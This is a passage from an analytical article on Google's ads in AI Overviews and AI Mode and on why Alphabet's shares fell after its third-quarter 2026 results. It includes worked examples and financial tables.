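If overviews earn the same rate and also lead people to search more, they increase Google's revenue. Google's internal experiment found 10% more queries of the types that show overviews. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is too imprecise to confirm that figure, but its results are consistent with it. People who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, roughly five more than people who did not, with a margin of error of about 17 either way, so the difference was not significant. A 10% increase in the 42% of searches that triggered overviews would add about four searches per person.

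Google made its statement in 2025, and overviews have since spread to more valuable searches. In a six-month study, Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, found that the share of results pages with an overview grew by 71% for searches by people comparing products, but fell by 5% for searches by people ready to buy. As overviews reach more searches that carry ads, even a small fall in ad clicks would cost Google more than it did in 2025.

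Overviews can also reduce revenue without earning less themselves, by leading people to AI Mode. Similarweb data reported by Goodwin links AI Mode's rapid growth to people arriving from AI Overviews. Suppose someone searches for "quiet washing machine", sees an overview with the usual ads around it, and then asks which model is most reliable. If that second question goes to AI Mode instead of another results page, the overview still earns its usual amount, and the lost revenue appears under AI Mode.

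## Can advertising in AI answers close the gap?

Google is responding to AI Mode's lower earnings by showing more ads there. Schindler told investors in October that the company was extending these ads "to more users and more queries" (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*).

In the earlier hypothetical example, 15% of AI Mode searches showed ads, and the average AI Mode search earned 1.5 cents, half as much as a classic search. Doubling the share with ads to 30% would close the gap only if the extra ads drew as many clicks at the same price. The extra ads would probably earn less, because many of the searches still without ads are worth less to advertisers. SE Ranking found that ads in AI Mode already appeared most often on expensive keywords.

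### How Google matches an ad to an answer

Advertisers can't directly buy a place in an AI answer. Google chooses ads from their existing search and shopping campaigns. Its help page *About ads and AI Overviews* gives the example of someone who asks "why is my pool green and how do I clean it". The question doesn't mention a product, but the AI Overview may suggest vacuuming the pool. Google uses both the question and the overview to infer that the person may want a pool vacuum, then looks for relevant ads.

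To appear inside an overview, an ad must win the usual auction and be relevant to the overview's content. Google doesn't show ads inside overviews on sensitive subjects such as finance, healthcare and gambling. Each restriction reduces the number of possible bidders.

Google requires advertisers to use broad match or a tool that works without keywords, such as AI Max, to appear in AI Overviews. AI Max uses the content of an advertiser's website to find suitable searches and write ads for them. Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, said that campaigns using broad match can appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode without AI Max, Search Engine Land reports. AI Max makes more campaigns eligible by applying broad matching to keywords that advertisers had set to match more strictly.

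In AI Mode, Google can use the whole conversation to choose an ad, according to *Google expands ad placements in AI Mode results* (Oboh, 2025). Adthena found that Google also assembled a new headline for almost every conversation from text the advertiser had supplied. When someone asked for the best auto insurance company, for example, the ad's headline began "Best Car Insurance 2026". About a third of the ads repeated at least half of the meaningful words in the user's question, while a quarter repeated none.

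### The new formats

In May 2026, Google announced several ad formats for AI search in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search*. In October, it added ads on follow-up questions, which it calls multiturn ads.

| Format | What the user sees | Status when Google announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational Discovery ads | An ad in AI Mode that Gemini tailors to the user's question | In testing, May 2026 |
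| Highlighted Answers | An ad within AI Mode's list of recommendations | In testing, May 2026 |
| Direct Offers | A discount or product bundle in AI Mode | Expansion of a pilot that began in January 2026 |
| AI-powered Shopping ads | A product ad in Search with an explanation written by Gemini | Planned for the months after May 2026 |
| Multiturn ads | Ads below AI Mode's answers to follow-up questions | Launching in the United States, October 2026 |

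Multiturn ads matter most in long conversations, which previously might have carried ads only below the first answer. On 6 November, Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable asked AI Mode which foldable phone to buy. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes four product ads below the answer, for phones costing $600 to $2,200. When Schwartz then asked whether one of the recommended phones needed a case, four more ads appeared, including one for a $46 case. More ads appeared after the third and fourth follow-ups.

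Those eight ads might earn less than twice as much as the first four, because a shop usually can't afford to pay as much for a click on an ad for a $46 case as for a $1,600 phone. But without ads on follow-up questions, Google would have earned nothing from the question about the case.

With multiturn ads, "closing the gap" could also mean earning as much from a conversation as from the classic searches it replaces. If a conversation with five questions replaces three classic searches that earn 3 cents each, it needs to earn 1.8 cents per question to bring in the same 9 cents. AI Mode would still earn 40% less per query, but Google would lose no revenue. That is an easier target than Forrester's condition, which is matching classic search on revenue per query.

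Google can also put several groups of ads around one answer. On 12 November, a search consultant posted screenshots of an AI Mode conversation about golf shoes, with four sponsored products from local retailers below the answer. A product panel opened from the answer showed more sponsored stores, and another analyst counted four ad placements in all. Rijo cautions against reading this as a reaction to the October results, because people had already seen at least one of the placements in March.

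### Ten more countries

On 28 October, the day of the results, Google said it was extending ads in AI Mode to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. It planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom by the end of the year. Rijo (2026) points out in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* that AI Mode was already available in more than 200 countries and territories, while its ads would run in only 11.

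The number of countries is a poor predictor of revenue because clicks generally cost much less in countries such as India, Nigeria and Pakistan than in the United States. In a hypothetical set of 300 AI Mode searches, 100 come from the United States, 100 from the ten new countries and 100 from everywhere else.

| | United States | Ten new countries | Everywhere else | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
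| Before the expansion | 100 searches at 2 cents | 100 searches at 0 cents | 100 searches at 0 cents | $2.00 |
| After the expansion | 100 searches at 2 cents | 100 searches at 0.3 cents | 100 searches at 0 cents | $2.30 |

The number of searches that can show ads doubles, but revenue rises by only 15%. Adding Britain could make more of a difference, because clicks there cost more. None of the countries Google named is in the European Union.

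The expansion began four weeks after the third quarter ended, so it could not have affected that quarter's revenue, and it will cover only about nine weeks of the fourth quarter. Google also tends to start cautiously. In November 2025, more than a year after Google launched ads inside AI Overviews, Adthena found only 13 such ads on 25,000 results pages, according to PPC Land.

### What Google has said about results

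Schindler told investors that early results were promising. The company has published one comparison to support this: people click on sponsored and unpaid products in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates. Schindler made the same point on the earnings call, according to *Google розширює пошукову рекламу зі штучним інтелектом по всьому світу* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site.

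Google did not publish the click rates, and comparing sponsored with unpaid products in AI Mode doesn't show how ads there perform against ads in classic search. For example, people could click on 2% of both sponsored and unpaid products in AI Mode but 5% of similar ads in classic search. Each ad shown in AI Mode would then get less than half as many clicks.

The comparison is still mildly encouraging for Google, because it suggests that a "Sponsored" label does not put many people off a product they want. But it covers only product listings. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, asks whether the same is true of text ads, which have no pictures to attract attention. Banks, insurers and plumbers, which pay for some of Google's most expensive clicks, rely mainly on text ads.

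The figures Google has published for AI Max are not specific to AI Mode either. In October 2025, Schindler said that AI Max had "unlocked billions of net-new queries", according to AdExchanger's *Google Shakes Off Its Troubles And Outperforms On Revenue Yet Again*. Five billion queries would be only about 0.1% of the searches Google handles in a year. They could be unusually valuable, since AI Max finds them for advertisers who want them, but in the quoted remark Schindler gives neither their value nor the period they cover.

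Google also says that advertisers who adopt AI Max get 27% more conversions, such as sales, than campaigns that mostly use stricter keyword matching, at a similar cost per conversion. The figure comes from Think with Google, the company's website for marketers. If a shop that spent $1,000 to get 50 sales saw the same increase, it would get about 64 sales and pay Google about $1,270. Google's total revenue might rise by less than $270, because some of the added sales may come from the shop's other campaigns or from rivals that also advertise on Google.

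### What happened when searches moved to phones

Pichai's comparison with the move to mobile phones appeals to investors because Google eventually made a lot of money from mobile search. From about 2011, people made a growing share of searches on phones, where advertisers typically paid less per click. Small screens made it harder to buy things, and shops often couldn't tell when a phone search led to a purchase on a computer or in a store.

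Google's quarterly results from those years show prices falling while clicks and revenue grew. Percentages in the table are changes from a year earlier.

| Fourth quarter | Paid clicks | Average price per click | Revenue from Google's own sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | +34% | −8% | $7.29 billion |
| 2012 | +24% | −6% | $8.64 billion |
| 2013 | +31% | −11% | $10.55 billion |
| 2014 | +14% | −3% | $12.43 billion |
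| 2015 | +31% | −13% | $14.94 billion |

Between the fourth quarters of 2010 and 2015, the average price of a click fell by about 35%, but the number of paid clicks more than tripled. Revenue from Google's own sites, including YouTube, doubled between the first and last rows of the table. The click figures also cover ads on partner sites, so the columns don't match exactly.

YouTube's video ads also lowered prices. In April 2015, Google's finance chief said that the price of a click on its own sites would have been rising without these ads, which Google counted as clicks and which earned less. The price declines in the later rows therefore overstate the effect of phones.

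AI Mode resembles phone search in some respects. People adopted both before Google had worked out how to place ads in them, and advertisers had to learn what the new clicks were worth. Google also made both harder for advertisers to avoid. In 2013 it combined phone and computer advertising in the same campaigns, although advertisers could still reduce their phone bids to zero. They can't opt out of AI Mode separately from the rest of Google Search.

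During the move to phones, however, rapid growth in clicks more than made up for falling prices. In the third quarter of 2026, prices rose 4% while growth in paid clicks slowed to 8%. The published figures show no similar surge in clicks, though AI Mode is only part of the total and its own figures may differ.

Google kept its results page when people began searching on phones. The screen was smaller, but Google could still put ads above the links and sell them through the same auction. Phones also let people search on a bus or in a shop, when they might not have searched otherwise. AI Mode has fewer places for ads, and some of its searches probably replace classic ones.

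Even if the comparison is right, the recovery may be slow. Prices were still falling in 2015, four years after the decline began. AI Mode could follow the same path and still earn less than classic search for several more years, which would fit both Pichai's optimism and much of Forrester's argument.

YouTube Shorts, Google's short-video service, is a more recent precedent. Shorts initially earned less than longer videos, but Schindler later told investors that the gap was starting to close, according to AdExchanger. By October 2025, more than three years after YouTube began placing ads in Shorts, Pichai said that Shorts earned more per hour watched than traditional YouTube videos, as PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads* reports. But YouTube could put ads between the clips, much as it already did with longer videos, whereas an ad in AI Mode has to fit the user's question.

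### Will advertisers pay for earlier questions?

Ads on early-stage questions in AI Mode give shops a chance to reach people before their rivals do. Jarboe advises advertisers to test whether this earlier advertising pays before committing their budgets to it.

The result can depend on how a shop counts its sales. In the next example, a shop pays 40 cents a click to advertise on questions about why washing machines shake. It makes $100 on each machine it sells, before advertising costs.

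| | Counting only immediate sales | Counting later sales too |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 clicks | $400 | $400 |
| Machines sold | 2 | 6 |
| Profit before advertising | $200 | $600 |
| Result after advertising | −$200 | +$200 |

The four people who buy later may return by typing the shop's name or clicking on another ad. If the shop gives the first ad no credit for those sales, it will stop bidding on a question that was profitable. But it could also credit the ad for people who would have come anyway. To measure the ad's effect reliably, the shop needs an experiment that shows the ads to one group of people and withholds them from a similar group.

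Google gives advertisers little information about how ads in AI answers perform. Its reports combine ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode with other ads at the top of the page, according to Search Engine Land. For example, a shop might get 900 clicks from classic search ads, with 4% leading to a sale, and 100 clicks from AI Mode ads, with 1% leading to a sale. It would see only the total of 37 sales from 1,000 clicks, or 3.7%, and could not tell that the AI Mode ads performed worse.

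If Google's automated bidding software predicts that AI Mode clicks lead to fewer sales, it can bid less for them on the advertiser's behalf. That would protect the advertiser from overpaying, but it would also keep AI Mode's revenue down even after Google added more ads.

The agency Seer Interactive writes in *From PMax to AI Max* that some advertisers are reluctant to use AI Max. The agency still recommends testing it, especially to advertisers who have become less visible as Google adds AI answers. The tools that get ads into more AI answers also take away some of advertisers' control over where their ads appear.

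### Trust and rival assistants

More ads could also make people trust or use AI answers less. A Highlighted Answer appears in a list of recommendations, where readers may assume that each item was chosen on merit. Google labels these ads "Sponsored" and says that Gemini writes an independent explanation to go with them, but Google earns money from the advertiser whose product Gemini is describing.

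*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun, Curran and colleagues, 2024) tested how 179 people reacted to a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. Some participants saw no ads, some saw labeled ads, and some saw unlabeled ads. People had trouble spotting the ads and rated answers with unlabeled ads more highly. But once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less.

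Google labels its ads and often places them below the answer, so the result may not apply directly to AI Mode. But it shows that Google can't rely on clicks and satisfaction ratings alone, because an ad that blends into the answer may do well on both until people realize it is an ad.

Google says its own research shows that people are comfortable with ads in AI Mode, but it has published little detail. Its claim that 75% of people make faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode comes from a survey of online shoppers who already used AI Mode or AI Overviews for shopping. The survey therefore left out people who disliked these features and stopped using them.

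In the short run, Google has a strong incentive to add ads even if some people object. If more ads raised revenue per AI Mode search from 1.5 to 3 cents, Google could lose up to half of those searches before AI Mode's revenue fell. Google would still earn money from people who left AI Mode for classic search, but if people moved to a rival, it could lose their classic searches too.

ChatGPT is the most obvious rival. When Google's ads began appearing in AI Mode in November 2025, the search consultant Brodie Clark wrote that ChatGPT had nothing close to Google's advertising infrastructure, according to MediaPost's *Google Begins Displaying Ads In 'AI Mode'*. OpenAI, which owns ChatGPT, began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 on ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription. It labeled the ads, placed them below the answers, and said advertisers could not influence what ChatGPT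 wrote.

Google is less likely to lose users over ads in AI Mode now that ChatGPT has ads too. But people can still choose an assistant without ads, such as Claude, which Anthropic said in February 2026 would remain ad-free.

OpenAI can also succeed with ads that earn much less than Google's. If a question in ChatGPT earns 1 cent from advertising, that is new revenue for OpenAI. If the same question earns Google 1 cent in AI Mode but would have earned 3 cents in classic search, Google has lost 2 cents. OpenAI could therefore build a successful advertising business without showing that AI answers can earn as much as the searches they replace.

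### The missing AI Mode button

Google could also limit the loss by sending fewer people to AI Mode. On 30 October, two days after the results, a user named Len Raleigh posted a screenshot of Google's search bar without its AI Mode button. Some reports described the missing button as a Google test, and one linked it to the fall in Alphabet's shares.

The evidence is one person's screenshot. Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce the change, and Rijo notes that Google had not commented in any of the reports. Raleigh saw it in a private Chrome window but still had AI Mode in other sessions and on other machines. Google often tests changes on small groups of users, and it had been changing how users reach AI Mode for more than a year. Removing one button would not remove AI Mode, and Google was extending its ads to ten more countries that same week.

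## How much of the fall in Alphabet's shares was about search?

On 29 October 2026, the day after the results, Alphabet's publicly traded voting shares (Class A) fell 12.6% to $283.82. Rijo reports that this was their worst day since the company went public in 2004 and that it erased about $482 billion of market value. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) ranks the loss as the second-largest ever, after Nvidia's in January 2025, but mistakenly gives the amount as half a billion dollars. Estimates made during the day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026).

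Four out of five companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose that day, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), so investors were reacting mainly to news about Alphabet rather than selling shares in general.

Search revenue was about $1.6 billion below expectations, roughly one three-hundredth of the market value Alphabet lost. A small miss can still cause a large fall, because a share's price depends on the profits investors expect over many years. If investors cut their forecast for search revenue growth from 15% to 12% a year for five years, the revenue they expect in the fifth year falls by 12%. But other parts of the results were also disappointing.

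### What else fell short

The next table compares the results with analysts' forecasts reported in Zhao, TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) and 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix. The forecasts differ slightly because each outlet relied on a different survey of analysts.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search & other revenue | about $64.9 billion | $63.35 billion |
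| YouTube ad revenue | $11.4 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Cloud revenue | $28.7 to $29.6 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Operating income | $43.2 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Earnings per share | about $3.00 | $2.12 |
| Cash from operations | $53.9 billion | $42.3 billion |
| Capital spending | $55.1 to $55.8 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$2.7 to −$3.5 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Net income fell 24% to $26.5 billion because of losses on Alphabet's shares in other companies, not because of search. Alphabet counts changes in the value of these shares as part of its net income. It lost $8.66 billion on them, after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua. That swing of $19.4 billion before tax is more than twice the fall in net income. Operating income, which excludes these gains and losses, rose 30%.

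Zhao reports that most of the loss came from Alphabet's stake in the rocket company SpaceX. Investors had already seen such holdings distort profit in the second quarter, when paper gains on SpaceX and the AI company Anthropic made up 69% of Alphabet's record $112 billion profit, according to Fortune (2026).

*알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026) reports that earnings would have been $2.67 per share without the losses on the stakes. That is still 35 cents below the forecast of $3.02. Alphabet has about 12.3 billion shares, so the missing search revenue would have added only 13 cents per share even if all of it had been untaxed profit.

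Search accounts for more of the shortfall in operating income. Alphabet missed the forecast by $2.6 billion, although Cloud earned $1.3 billion more than analysts expected. The rest of the company was therefore about $3.9 billion short, and lower search revenue could explain up to $1.6 billion of that. A $1.0 billion charge for two European Union fines, which Rijo found in the quarterly filing, may explain some of the remainder.

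### More spending than cash

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. For Alphabet, that was $42.3 billion minus $51.4 billion, or −$9.1 billion. It was negative for the second quarter in a row, and before 2026 it had not been negative in any quarter since Alphabet went public.

Alphabet spent less on property and equipment than analysts expected, so the surprise came from its operations, which brought in $11.6 billion less cash than forecast. The missing search revenue could account for at most about a seventh of that shortfall. Rijo also reports that Alphabet paid $5.2 billion for a European fine over Android, Google's phone software, which may have been part of it.

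The spending was still more than double the $24 billion of a year earlier. Alphabet kept its plan to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that this leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter. Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027. To help pay for this, it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt. New shares leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, and high interest rates made borrowing expensive.

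The July results offer a useful comparison, because Alphabet's shares also fell then, when search was doing well.

| | Results in July | Results in October |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the shares the next day | About 7% | 12.6% |
| Growth in search revenue | 17% | 12% |
| Search revenue compared with forecasts | About 0.2% below | About 2.5% below |
| Free cash flow | Negative for the first time | Negative again |
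| Capital spending plan for 2026 | Raised to $195–205 billion | Unchanged |
| Growth in Cloud revenue | 82% | 103% |

In July, Alphabet raised its spending plan for the third time that year, and it had bought back none of its own shares for two quarters, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026). Worries about spending could evidently cause a large fall in the shares even if search contributed little.

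But subtracting July's 7% fall from October's 12.6% fall would not isolate the effect of search. Investors already knew the 2026 spending plan by October, so repeating it should have had less effect on the price. The weak search figure and the size of the cash shortfall were newer information. Search may therefore have caused more of the October fall than its small part in the accounts suggests.

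### How analysts read the results

Citi blamed search for most of the disappointing quarter. Its analysts wrote that slower search growth had outweighed the good news from Cloud, according to *大行评级｜花旗：降Alphabet目标价至375美元，整体不确定性上升* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. They still recommended buying the shares.

According to Zhao, the investor Gene Munster said that a search miss without one-time causes could revive fears that chatbots would slow Google's growth. Google named several temporary causes, so the quarter does not clearly meet Munster's condition. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked whether AI was beginning to affect more of the searches that make money. Google has not published the figures needed to answer his question.

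Schindler told investors on the call that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that most would not otherwise have happened. If so, fewer than half replace classic searches. Under the earlier estimate based on Similarweb's figures, AI Mode would have taken less than 1.7 percentage points off search growth even if it earned nothing.

However, Schindler did not explain how Google decides which queries are incremental. If the count includes follow-ups such as "yes", most AI Mode queries could be incremental even if most conversations replaced classic searches. The estimate also treats every search as equally valuable.

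Ethan Feller of Zacks, an investment research firm, called the quarter a setback for the AI boom rather than a break in it, and pointed to Cloud's 103% growth as proof of demand. Cloud's operating income tripled, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. Customers had signed contracts for $561 billion of future Cloud revenue, and Alphabet expects to receive about 55% of it within two years, according to Wallstreetcn.

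Brent Thill of Jefferies was less impressed, saying that Cloud was the only business to beat forecasts and that investors had already expected it to grow by about 100%, so 103% was only slightly better. This may be why Cloud's strong result did little to support the shares.

Two academics interviewed by Marketplace also disagreed. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington said that Google was "cannibalizing its own product" as people who relied on AI Overviews stopped clicking on ads. But Agarwal and Sen found no measurable loss of ad clicks from overviews in their experiment, and Schindler attributed lower earnings to AI Mode. Tom Davenport of Babson College called the fall in the shares an overreaction, because Google had usually found ways to make money from new technology. That record is a reason to expect better ads in AI Mode, but it doesn't show how soon they will come.

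### Why search matters to the spending

Cloud produced 27% of Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter. Most of the remaining $29.5 billion came from Google Services, the division that includes search, YouTube and subscriptions. Alphabet does not publish search's profit separately, but search brings in about two-thirds of the division's revenue. A lasting slowdown in search would leave Alphabet with less of its own money to invest, so it would have to borrow more, sell more shares or spend less.

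Alphabet would find it difficult to cut spending at short notice. It has promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity, video rights and other items over the coming years, according to Rijo. Its contracts with customers cover $567.7 billion of future revenue. Part of what Alphabet buys is for its own products, so the two figures need not match, but advertising revenue will have to cover some of the difference.

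Capital spending also reduces profit later, because Alphabet subtracts the cost of a server from profit gradually, over the years it expects to use the server. This is called depreciation. Goldman Sachs expects Alphabet's depreciation and amortization (the same treatment for assets such as patents) to rise from $38.8 billion in 2026 to $75.0 billion in 2027.

Search brought in about $250 billion over the past four quarters. Growth of 17% would add about $42 billion in a year, more than the increase in depreciation, while 12% would add only $30 billion. These figures compare scale and don't forecast profit, because search revenue has its own costs and Cloud customers pay for many of the servers. But they show why five points of search growth matter more to investors when Alphabet is spending this much.

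### What an AI answer costs

AI search can also reduce profit by raising costs. Google returns a page of links by looking up pages in an index it has already built. It must also run a large model on expensive chips to write an AI answer, and AI Mode carries out many related searches for each question.

Google has said how far the cost of an AI answer has fallen, but not what an answer costs. In October 2024, Pichai said that Google had cut the cost of queries with AI Overviews by more than 90% in 18 months. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, he said that the unit cost of running Gemini had fallen by 78% during 2025. In July 2026, he said that AI Mode responses were cheaper than at any time since launch.

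These reductions are large, but total costs can still rise if people use AI more. The 78% covers Gemini as a whole, not just Search. If the cost of an AI Mode answer fell by 78% in a year while the number of answers doubled every quarter, growing sixteenfold, the total cost would rise to about 3.5 times its starting level (0.22 × 16).

Lower costs also can't make up for missing ad revenue beyond a certain point. The next table uses invented figures, in cents per search.

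| | Revenue | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic search | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| AI Mode search | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AI Mode search after a 78% cost cut | 1.50 | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| AI Mode search that costs nothing | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

The cost cut more than doubles what Google keeps from an AI Mode search. But even if the answer cost nothing to produce, Google would keep only about half as much as it does from a classic search, so it would still need better advertising to close the gap.

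AI answers also compete with Cloud for computing power. According to Wallstreetcn, Google says a shortage of computing power is limiting Cloud's growth. Google has been renting extra capacity from other companies at higher cost, and management warned in July that this would put modest pressure on third-quarter profit margins, according to S&P Global (2026). A chip that is answering questions in AI Mode can't serve a paying Cloud customer at the same time, so the cost of an AI answer may include the Cloud revenue that Google gives up.

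### Lower targets from the banks

Several banks lowered their price targets, which are estimates of what a share will be worth in about a year.

| Bank | Old target | New target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $435 | $385 | −11.5% |
| JPMorgan | $425 | $375 | −11.8% |
| Citi | $447 | $375 | −16.1% |

All three new price targets are more than 30% above the closing price on 29 October. Goldman kept its buy recommendation. Citi said it cut its target because of greater overall uncertainty, and it expects investors to watch AI search advertising and the 2027 spending plan.

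Goldman cut its estimates of earnings per share for 2027 and 2028 by only about 3%, much less than it cut its price target. It also now values each dollar of operating profit at $24, down from $26. The bank expects free cash flow of about −$12.6 billion in 2026 and −$40.6 billion in 2027. The main risks it lists for the shares include disruption of search and the effect of heavy investment on profit margins.
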